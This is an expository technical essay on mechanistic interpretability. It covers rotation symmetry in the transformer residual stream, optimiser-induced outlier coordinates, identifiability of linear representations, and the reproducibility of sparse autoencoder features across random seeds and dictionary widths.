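Suppose a layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $M$. If we replace $h$ with $Sh$ and $M$ with $MS^{-1}$, where $S$ is any invertible matrix, then $S^{-1}$ and $S$ cancel, so the product stays the same, $(MS^{-1})(Sh) = Mh$.

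In a transformer, the cancellation has to work along the whole *residual stream*, the running sum to which every layer adds its update. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, show how to do this for any orthogonal matrix $Q$, which is a rotation or reflection ($Q^\top Q = I$). With each activation written as a row $x$, they change the weights as follows:

| Part of the network | Original weights | New weights |
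|---|---|---|
| table of token vectors | $W_{\text{embd}}$ | $W_{\text{embd}}\,Q$ |
| matrices that read from the stream | $W_{\text{in}}$ | $Q^\top W_{\text{in}}$ |
| matrices that write to the stream | $W_{\text{out}}$ | $W_{\text{out}}\,Q$ |
| final matrix that scores the next token | $W_{\text{head}}$ | $Q^\top W_{\text{head}}$ |

The stream now starts as $xQ$. A layer that reads it computes $(xQ)(Q^\top W_{\text{in}}) = xW_{\text{in}}$, so everything inside the layer proceeds as before. The layer then writes its old update multiplied by $Q$, and the new sum is the old sum multiplied by $Q$. The final matrix undoes the rotation, and every token gets its old score. (Constants that a layer adds to the stream need rotating too.)

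All layers add to the same stream, so they must all use the same $Q$. *ARO* (2026) describes this as one coupled rotation of every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, and notes that researchers have studied it less than a separate freedom inside each attention head. A head compares tokens by taking dot products of query and key vectors, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that rotating both together leaves those products unchanged.

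Between the layers, transformers also normalise the stream. The common method, RMSNorm, divides each activation vector by its length (up to a constant). Rotation preserves length, so the division and the rotation can be done in either order. But RMSNorm usually then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, and that step does not commute with rotation. *QuaRot* (2024) therefore absorbs the scales into the neighbouring weight matrices before rotating.

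The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which removes the activation's component along the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. LayerNorm therefore treats that direction differently from the rest, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Ashkboos and his co-authors move the subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream. Everything that arrives there then has mean zero, and an RMSNorm can do the remaining rescaling.

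*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) at first describes the freedom to change basis more broadly, as covering any full-rank linear map. This holds for a transformer without normalisation. With normalisation, it fails for a map that stretches one axis, because the map changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, and dividing by length before the map then gives a different result from dividing after it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) accordingly switches from general invertible matrices to orthogonal ones once its argument includes normalisation layers.

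The symmetry holds in practice too. Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model, and its loss changed by far less than it does between random seeds. Ashkboos and colleagues compress models by rotating the axes towards the directions in which activations vary most, then deleting the least important ones. LLaMA-2 70B kept 99% of its performance on tasks for which it had no further training, with up to 25% of its parameters removed. Only the deletion reduces accuracy, because the rotation leaves the model's output unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) adds that $Q$ can be a rectangular matrix that maps the stream into a wider one, so the model's behaviour does not determine even the number of coordinates.

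Suppose coordinate 7 of the residual stream is high on French text. In a rotated copy of the model with identical outputs, coordinate 7 may be an uninterpretable mixture. The French direction still exists but no longer lies along an axis.

### Where rotation fails

In the construction above, the rotation cancels at the entrance to each layer. The feed-forward part of a layer then multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a function such as ReLU to each entry separately, and multiplies by another matrix. A rotation applied just before the ReLU could not, in general, be undone by another rotation after it. For example, suppose two of the intermediate entries are $h = (1, -1)$. ReLU turns them into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $h$ by 45 degrees, it becomes $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results have lengths 1 and 1.41, so no later rotation can turn one into the other.

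ReLU commutes with reordering the entries and with multiplying any of them by a positive number. Smoother functions commute only with the reordering. A researcher can therefore reorder and rescale these intermediate neurons in a ReLU network, but mixing them gives a different network. The neurons form a *privileged basis*, which is one that the network's operations single out.

This is a reason to examine such neurons one at a time, but it does not guarantee that each has a simple meaning, because training can still spread a property over many of them.

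### Axes that training singles out

By this reasoning, the residual stream should have no privileged basis. Yet Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates of large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would contribute only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each of $d$ coordinates. Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, for which that share is under 3%, but a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates.

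They measured the effect by *kurtosis*, which is high when a few values are far more extreme than the rest and equals 3 for a normal distribution (some researchers subtract the 3 and report "excess" kurtosis). If features point in random directions, the entries of an activation should look normally distributed. The real activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3. High kurtosis is evidence of a privileged basis, but a value of 3 is weaker evidence against one, since normally distributed features would also produce it.

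They then looked for the cause of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that is the same in every rotated basis made the outliers, if anything, more extreme. Rounding errors seemed an unlikely cause, because rotating the finished model had barely affected its loss. They next trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the baseline, and the kurtosis of the stream was about 3. The outliers reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in when all layers shared one rotation, but almost vanished when every read and write had its own. Evidently, the layers produce the outliers together by computing in the same axes.

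That left the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights straight against the gradient, whichever axes are used. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. For a gradient of $(2, 1)$, Adam's first step is about equally large on both axes, so it lies along $(1, 1)$. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient can have coordinates $(0.71, 2.12)$. Adam again takes equal steps on both axes, but this step lies along $(1, 0)$ in the original coordinates. The axes in which the computer stores the weights therefore affect what the network learns. Elhage and his co-authors identified Adam as the cause only provisionally.

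Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 models, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam and about 3 for SGD. Their SGD model also predicted text worst, which makes that comparison less clear. But they also built a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients before computing its statistics. Together with a change to the attention function, this variant cut kurtosis from 1657 to 3.1 without hurting performance.

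*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) attributes extreme outliers to the interaction between the optimiser and normalisation, not to Adam alone. Changing either one suppressed the outliers. Replacing Adam with SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated parameter space, lowered kurtosis, whose minimum here is 1, from 61.4 to 5.1. Keeping Adam but removing the normalisation layers, with other changes to keep training stable, held kurtosis under 10 in a model with 7 billion parameters, where the standard design exceeded 600.

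Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with Muon, an optimiser that adapts its steps to whole weight matrices instead of single weights. Combining Muon with a single scale for each normalisation layer and extra matrices next to the token vectors reduced excess kurtosis from 1,818.56 to 0.04. Models trained with Muon but without the full set of changes still had values between about 67 and 1,575. Some models' streams may therefore have privileged axes while others do not. Moonshot AI, for example, trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026).

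The outliers may still be useful. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, find coordinates that stay large on almost all tokens in Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. Because RMSNorm divides by the length of the whole activation, one huge entry shrinks all the others. A standard model failed to train when they capped its activations at 100. The learned scales on these coordinates are tiny (0.006 in one case, against an average near 1), so the large entries rescale the rest of the activation but contribute little directly.

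These results are compatible with the rotation symmetry. A large component shrinks the others during normalisation whichever way it points, so rotation preserves this effect but not the component's alignment with an axis, which seems to come mostly from training. A giant coordinate reflects something real about the stored weights, but its size is poor evidence that it represents a property of the input, since these coordinates are large on nearly every input.

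### Angles need an inner product

Rotations preserve lengths and angles, but other invertible linear maps can change them. Take the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are perpendicular, and apply the map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x + y, y)$. The first direction stays at $(1, 0)$ and the second moves to $(1, 1)$. Their *cosine similarity*, the dot product divided by the product of their lengths, goes from 0 to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

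No linear probe loses anything. A probe with weights $(a, b)$ read $ax + by$ before the map. Give it the weights $(a, b - a)$, and on the new activations it reads

$$a(x + y) + (b - a)y = ax + by.$$

The map therefore changes the directions that *read* the two coordinates from $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$. Before the map, the two features had a cosine of 0, whether we compared the directions along which they move the activation or the probes that detect them. Now the cosine is $0.71$ for those directions and $-0.71$ for the probes.

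(Training may not find the rewritten probe. If it penalises large weights, $(1, -1)$ costs more than $(1, 0)$ did, and on limited data the probe may come out differently.)

Within the residual stream, normalisation limits the exact symmetry to rotations, which preserve angles. At the last step there is more freedom. A language model multiplies a vector for the context, $\lambda(x)$, by a vector for each possible next token, $\gamma(y)$, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax function. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out what this step leaves open. For any invertible matrix $A$ and constant vector $\gamma_0$, define

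$$g(y) = A(\gamma(y) - \gamma_0), \qquad \ell(x) = A^{-\top}\lambda(x).$$

Then $\ell(x) \cdot g(y) = \lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y) - \lambda(x) \cdot \gamma_0$. The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and the probabilities do not change. The model's predictions therefore don't determine the angle between two token vectors.

Steck and colleagues described this problem in 2024, using simple recommendation models that score an item by the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying one coordinate of every item vector by a constant, and dividing the same coordinate of every user vector by that constant, leaves the scores unchanged but can change the cosine between items. For example, items at $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first coordinate by ten changes the cosine to 0.98, while multiplying the second by ten instead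 changes it to $-0.98$. With one common penalty on large weights, the training objective has the same value under any such rescaling. A different penalty determines the scale, but for reasons that may have nothing to do with which items are alike.

One response is to choose the inner product deliberately. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a *causal inner product* in 2023, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, have perpendicular directions. They estimate it from the covariance matrix $C$ of the token vectors, replacing the ordinary product $\gamma \cdot \gamma'$ with $\gamma^\top C^{-1} \gamma'$. In the example above, this would undo the damage. If a map $A$ changes every token vector, the covariance becomes $ACA^\top$, and

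$$(A\gamma)^\top (ACA^\top)^{-1} (A\gamma') = \gamma^\top C^{-1} \gamma'.$$

Angles measured this way don't change under any invertible linear map, but they do depend on which tokens are included and how each is weighted in the covariance. Adding rare tokens to the vocabulary could therefore change the angle between two common ones. Also, for any two directions that don't lie on one line, some inner product makes them perpendicular, so perpendicularity is evidence only for pairs that weren't used to choose the inner product.

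The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks encode concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in when two representations count as the same. If they count as the same whenever an invertible linear map connects them, we can meaningfully say that a concept has a direction, but not that two concepts are orthogonal. To say that, we need to restrict the maps to a narrower class, such as rotations, or specify an inner product.

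### What the outputs determine

The outputs don't determine the angles in the last layer, but they do determine much else. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call a quantity *identifiable up to* a class of equivalent descriptions if the evidence determines the class but not the member. For the last layer of a language model, the class is very small.

Roeder and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in 2021. Write $f(x)$ for the context vector and $g(y)$ for the token vector, and suppose the model's probabilities are the softmax of $f(x) \cdot g(y)$. Suppose a second model with vectors $f'$ and $g'$ of the same dimension $d$ gives exactly the same probabilities on every input. Comparing each token $y$ with a fixed token $y_0$ gives

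$$f(x) \cdot \big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big) = f'(x) \cdot \big(g'(y) - g'(y_0)\big).$$

Now assume that there are $d$ tokens whose differences from $y_0$ are linearly independent in both models. Stack the differences as the rows of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$. Then $Lf(x) = L'f'(x)$ for every input, and so

$$f(x) = L^{-1}L'f'(x).$$

A single invertible matrix maps one model's context vectors to the other's, so any property that can be linearly decoded from this layer in one model can also be linearly decoded from it in the other.

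The assumption about the tokens, known as *diversity*, is plausible for language models because they have many more tokens than dimensions. If it fails, the outputs don't depend on the part of $f(x)$ that is perpendicular to all the differences, so two models can differ there and still make the same predictions. In *All or None* (2024), Marconato and colleagues drop the diversity assumption and ask which linear properties, if they hold in one model, must hold in every model with the same predictions. An example is parallelism, as when the step from "easy" to "easiest" points the same way as the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". When the theorem above applies, parallelism is preserved because a difference that is a multiple of another remains the same multiple after any linear map.

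These theorems require identical probabilities, which two separately trained models never have. Even small differences can matter, because $L^{-1}$ magnifies errors along any direction in which the tokens barely differ. The theorems also cover only the last layer, where the network takes dot products with the activation. Earlier activations feed into nonlinear functions, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

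Identifying features only up to an invertible linear map doesn't tell us which directions are the features, because any invertible linear mixture of them is also allowed. Narrowing the possibilities requires more assumptions or different data. Sparse autoencoders, for example, choose directions by sparsity. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that trains on pairs of inputs that differ in some concepts. It provably recovers those concepts up to order and scale, provided they change in sufficiently varied combinations. If sentiment and topic always changed together in the data, the method could not separate them.

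In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well existing methods identify known concepts. They generated 382,459 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on two models' activations. Simple classifiers could recover all four concepts almost perfectly from the autoencoders' latents, so by this measure the methods had identified the concepts up to a linear map. Identification up to order and sign would require each concept to match a single latent, but a classifier generally needed about ten latents per concept before its accuracy levelled off.

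### What survives each change of coordinates

Nonlinear changes of coordinates preserve less than linear ones, even when they are one-to-one. The map from $(x, y)$ to $(x, y + x^2)$ can be reversed by subtracting $x^2$, but it bends the horizontal axis into a parabola. The switch from "mine" to colour in the idealised Othello network is also one-to-one, and it changes which of the two a linear probe can recover.

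In the table, a subspace "survives" if the transformation maps it to a subspace. For linear decodability, the probe may change along with the activations. The entries for outputs assume that the network is rebuilt, with the neighbouring weights adjusted to compensate for the new coordinates.

| Finding | Rotation | General invertible linear map | Nonlinear bijection |
|---|---|---|---|
| what a single neuron or coordinate encodes | no | no | no |
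| lengths and angles | yes | no, unless the inner product changes too | no |
| subspaces | yes | yes | not in general |
| linear decodability | yes | yes | not in general |
| Shannon information | yes | yes | yes |
| outputs | yes, in the residual stream, once RMSNorm's scales are in the neighbouring weights | yes, where only matrices touch the activation; normalisation and ReLU generally prevent it | only if the next layer can first compute the inverse |

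## How far feature dictionaries depend on seed and size

A model's outputs don't determine which directions are features, so researchers usually also assume that features are sparse. A language model may distinguish many thousands of subjects, but any passage involves only a few of them, so most features should be absent from most activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is trained to find directions with this property.

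### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

An SAE is a small network that rebuilds another network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$, almost all of them zero, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation $\hat h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Researchers call each entry of $z$ a *latent*. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values, and often small positive ones, to zero. Each latent has an encoder direction, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, that determines which activations switch it on, and a decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, that it adds to the reconstruction. The decoder directions make up the *dictionary*, and the number of them is its *width*. Researchers usually make the width much larger than the number of entries in $h$ because of the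 theory of superposition, in which networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

Training minimises the average of

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,S(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, typically through the sum of the entries of $z$ (an L1 penalty), and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The TopK variant instead keeps only the $k$ largest entries. A person or a language model labels the latents only after training, by reading the passages that activate each one and describing it.

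A small example shows why sparsity might single out one dictionary. Suppose two features never occur together, so that every activation lies along $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. A dictionary with those two directions can represent each activation with one latent. If the dictionary is rotated by 45 degrees, to $(0.71,-0.71)$ and $(0.71,0.71)$, reconstructing $(1,0)$ takes both latents at 0.71 each, which raises the L1 penalty from 1 to 1.41. Reconstructing $(0,1)$ would take a negative entry, which the SAE doesn't allow. The rotation therefore increases the SAE's loss, though it doesn't affect how well a linear probe can perform.

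*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for large dictionaries. It assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features out of $M$, that the sum always determines which features went into it, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs, with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same width can rebuild the activations exactly with the same number of active latents, and no dictionary of any width can do it with fewer. A narrower dictionary would sometimes need at least $2K$ active latents.

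Real SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, and their training can settle in any of many local optima, so the theorem leaves the practical question open. Researchers had hoped for a unique, complete list of features that don't break down into smaller ones, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

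One way to test whether an SAE's features are unique is to train it twice with different random seeds, which set the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same data in the same order. Because the order of latents is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents by this rule. For a dictionary with 131K latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

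Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the latent was active. The most similar latent in the other run responded to fragments of longer words, and the two had an alignment of just 0.10. On average, though, latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions.

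Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran a much larger version of the test, with 96 TopK SAEs of 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. For every latent in one run, they computed the share of the other 95 runs that contained a latent with a similar decoder direction, again with a threshold of 0.7. This share averaged about 75%. Roughly half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 8 to 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

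The unstable latents also had less effect on the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Gerasimov and his co-authors allowed for this by deleting four unstable latents for every stable one, but deleting the unstable latents still did far less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A researcher therefore has better reason to expect a latent for the construction "so as to" to reappear in the next run than one for words that begin with "Whit" or "Wal".

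### Why the headline figures disagree

Much of the difference between 75% and 30% comes from what the researchers counted as a match. The figures appear to conflict because a mean reappearance rate is the same quantity as the average share of latents that one run has in common with another.

Matching latents one to one or matching each to its nearest neighbour makes little difference. Both teams checked this, and in Gerasimov and colleagues' data the two methods matched nearly identical sets of latents. Requiring encoders to agree can matter a great deal, because a latent's encoder depends on nearby latents in the same dictionary. Suppose a latent adds the direction $(1,0)$ in both runs, while its neighbour adds $(0,1)$ in the first run and $(0.8,0.6)$ in the second. To find the latent's share of an activation $(x,y)$, the first encoder can use $x$ alone, but the second must subtract the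 neighbour's share and compute $x - 1.33y$. The latent's decoder directions are identical, but its encoder directions, $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1.33)$, have a cosine of 0.6, so it fails Paulo and Belrose's test.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, scored the same dictionaries under both rules. For SAEs they trained on images of handwritten digits with the usual settings, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.7% passed the stricter test.

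| Study | Source of activations | Width | Directions that must match | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 512 | decoder | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | decoder | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | decoder | 54.5% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder | about 75% |
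| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131K | encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia 70M | 16,384 | decoder | under 10% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia 70M | 16,384 | encoder and decoder | under 2% |

Agreement between runs also depends on dictionary width. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93.3% across five runs of a dictionary with only 15 latents. In the first three rows of the table, the matched share falls as the dictionary gets wider, but the number of matched latents rises from 470 to 17,856. The wider dictionaries therefore have many more matched latents and many more unmatched ones. The share matters more to someone who wants a complete list of features, and the count to someone who wants to know whether any features are reproducible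 at all.

Stability doesn't always decline as dictionaries grow. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of stable latents rose from 34% to 39% in layer 4 of GPT-2 and fell from 51% to 32% in layer 7 of Pythia 160M. Width and matching rule also don't explain why the dictionaries for Pythia 70M agree so much less than those for GPT-2 at the same width. Differences in the models and in how the SAEs were trained presumably account for the remaining variation.

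Researchers can also increase agreement between SAEs, but with trade-offs. On GPT-2, 81% of latents were stable in SAEs with an L1 penalty, against 52% in TopK SAEs of about the same sparsity, but the L1 SAEs captured 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, which raised strict sharing on Pythia 70M from under 2% to about 35% of the surviving latents. In one of these SAEs, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived, and they suspect that much of the gain came from the smaller dictionary.

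Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this loss by pooling the latents of several runs, keeping the ones that recurred most often and retraining briefly. The resulting dictionary was more stable and reconstructed activations almost as well as before. Retraining made some of the chosen latents less reproducible, which suggests that the unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

### What a larger dictionary adds

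Changing an SAE's width changes which features it finds, as well as how many. Leask and colleagues cite a known case in which a larger dictionary replaced a single latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) with three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. But larger dictionaries also contain latents for concepts that smaller ones seem to miss, such as particular chemical elements.

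Leask et al. tell these cases apart by inserting latents from a large SAE into a small one, a method they call *stitching*. Suppose the small SAE's base64 latent already reconstructs a component of length 3 in an activation. Inserting the large SAE's "digits" latent next to it adds that component a second time, so the squared error rises from 0 to 9. The error returns to 0 once the new latents replace the old one. Now suppose the component represents a chemical element that the small SAE has no latent for. The error starts at 9, and inserting the new latent reduces it to 0. A latent that lowers the error when inserted is *novel*, and one that has to replace another is a *reconstruction latent*.

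Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they sorted the larger dictionary's latents by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one. On GPT-2, adding a latent that scored below 0.7 to the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the reconstruction error, while adding one that scored above 0.7 tended to increase it. They then moved in steps from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by inserting the low-scoring latents and swapping the others in groups. Each step improved the reconstruction on average, so the small dictionaries had missed some features altogether.

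Even a wide dictionary may not be complete. Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller ones, which suggested that these were combinations of the smaller SAEs' latents. Leask and his co-authors illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1, the L1 penalty for a blue square is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with a combined one, for the same reconstruction. So given room for nine latents, the sparsity penalty favours the combinations.

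(This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, because these data break its assumptions. Every blue square is exactly as blue as it is square. If the two strengths varied independently, a single "blue square" direction could not rebuild them all.)

To look for combinations in real dictionaries, Leask and his co-authors trained a *meta-SAE*, which treats the decoder directions of one SAE as its data and looks for a sparse description of them. It described a latent for "Einstein" as a sum of directions that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and many of these directions resembled latents from smaller SAEs. They infer that latents in large dictionaries often aren't atomic, and that the choice of width is subjective. The decomposition shows that the "Einstein" direction shares components with others, but not that the model computes Einstein from those components or that "Germany"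 is any more basic.

### Features that persist across sizes

Peng and colleagues think that splitting is a phase that dictionaries pass through. They start from the assumption that a true list of features exists and prove what an undersized dictionary should then do. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features beyond the $m$ most common. If a dictionary of width $m$ has the right sparsity and comes close enough to the lowest possible error, it recovers every feature with

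$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. As $m$ grows, the tail $T(m)$ shrinks, and rarer features clear the bar. The guaranteed features grow more slowly than the dictionary, however. If the frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, their number grows only like $\sqrt{m}$. The theory therefore allows what the table shows, a rising count of shared latents and a falling percentage.

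One study compared SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, trained on text embeddings (vectors that summarise a whole text) from two models. About 70% of the latents in the dictionaries of width 4,096 had a counterpart in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. For principal components, the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

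One prediction is that a feature that disappears through splitting should come back. The table follows latents for words beginning with "a" across three widths of the Gemini dictionaries and shows, for each two-letter beginning, the share of words on which each latent is active.

| Width | Latent | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | what is left of "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
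| 2,048 | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 131,072 | "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

At width 2,048 there is no good latent for "begins with a". Its direction is still present in the "ab" latent, whose direction is a mixture of "ab" (with a weight of 0.85) and "a" (0.36). A dictionary with only a few latents for this family does best when each common case has its own latent that includes the shared part. A dictionary with more latents can represent the shared part and the special parts separately. The largest dictionary also has separate latents for "ah", "ap" and "as".

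Peng and his co-authors add that the dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest one. Splitting therefore seems to come at least partly from too strict a limit on active latents, and the same may be true of the "blue square" combinations.

This is good evidence for more continuity between dictionaries than the seed experiments suggest, but weaker evidence for a true list of features. The experiments used embeddings, and the researchers leave the residual stream to later work. In their analysis of mixtures, they use the largest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for the true features, so those latents count as pure by definition, even though a still larger dictionary might split them. Also, only about half the latents in a dictionary of width 32,768 had counterparts in both of the larger dictionaries.

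Even in their own theory, the data don't always determine a feature's direction. Suppose that texts about dogs always count as texts about pets. For any positive $\lambda$,

$$z_p a_p + z_d a_d = (z_p + \lambda z_d)\,a_p + z_d\,(a_d - \lambda a_p),$$

where $a_p$ and $a_d$ are the directions for "pet" and "dog" and $z_p$ and $z_d$ are their strengths. Both sides give the same activation, and each latent is active on exactly the same texts as before. But if $a_p$ and $a_d$ are perpendicular and of length 1, the two versions of the dog direction have a cosine of 0.55 when $\lambda = 1.5$. A rule that compares directions would report two different features, and a rule that asks only when each latent is active would report one.

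### Turning a ring of directions

The dictionary also fails to be unique when a concept occupies more than one dimension. Suppose that the activations for some concept lie evenly around a circle, $h = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ with every angle $\theta$ equally likely, and that an SAE covers the circle with $n$ equally spaced directions, of which it may use one at a time. If the nearest direction is at an angle $\delta$ to the activation, the best coefficient is $\cos\delta$ and the squared error is $\sin^2\delta$. Since $\delta$ is equally likely to be anything between $-\pi/n$ and $\pi/n$, the average error is

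$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\delta\,d\delta = \frac12 - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

For eight directions, the error is about 0.05. The formula doesn't depend on the ring's position, so rotating the whole ring by any angle leaves the error and sparsity unchanged. Two runs will recover the same plane for the circle, but there is no reason to expect the same directions within it.

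Whether a ring of feature directions can be rotated without raising the error depends on the data. Leask et al. mention earlier work in which latents for weekday names formed a cycle. If the data were seven evenly spaced points, a ring of seven directions could line up with them and have no error, but rotating the ring half a step would raise the error to 0.19.

The example also shows that the 0.7 threshold can miss differences between dictionaries. With two rings of eight, each latent is within 22.5 degrees of one in the other ring, a cosine of at least 0.92, so every latent would count as matched even though the two dictionaries divide the circle at different points. With rings of three, nearest neighbours can be 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, and matches can fail. Non-uniqueness therefore shows up as instability only when the directions within each dictionary are far enough apart.

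Bhalla and colleagues argued in 2026, as Gerasimov and colleagues summarise it, that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of SAE directions, so we should expect runs to differ. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other twenty lay in a common plane. The SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the planes found in different runs matched better than chance. By the arithmetic above, rotating latents that evenly cover a plane would not by itself push the rate that low at a threshold of 0.7. The latents probably also covered the plane unevenly or mixed it with directions outside it.

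They found something similar in GPT-2. A subspace fitted to the unstable latents of one run described those of other runs almost as well as it described its own. However, these subspaces have an effective dimension between 59% and 65% of the 768 available, or roughly 450 to 500. A subspace of 450 dimensions contains 59% of the squared length of an average random direction, so a good deal of overlap is expected by chance. More convincingly, a classifier they trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run did almost as well on other runs. The unstable latents seem to lie in a particular region of activation space, but Gerasimov and his co-authors don't claim that every one of them comes from an ambiguity like the ring's.

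### Random networks and random dictionaries

A clear description is not enough to show that a latent is a feature of the model. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and the latents still received plausible descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with an untrained GPT-2 and confirmed that descriptions could score highly, but the latents were not reproducible across seeds. The share of stable latents collapsed over a wide range of thresholds, whereas it stayed large on the trained network. In this case, reproducibility across seeds therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one, which the descriptions alone would not do.

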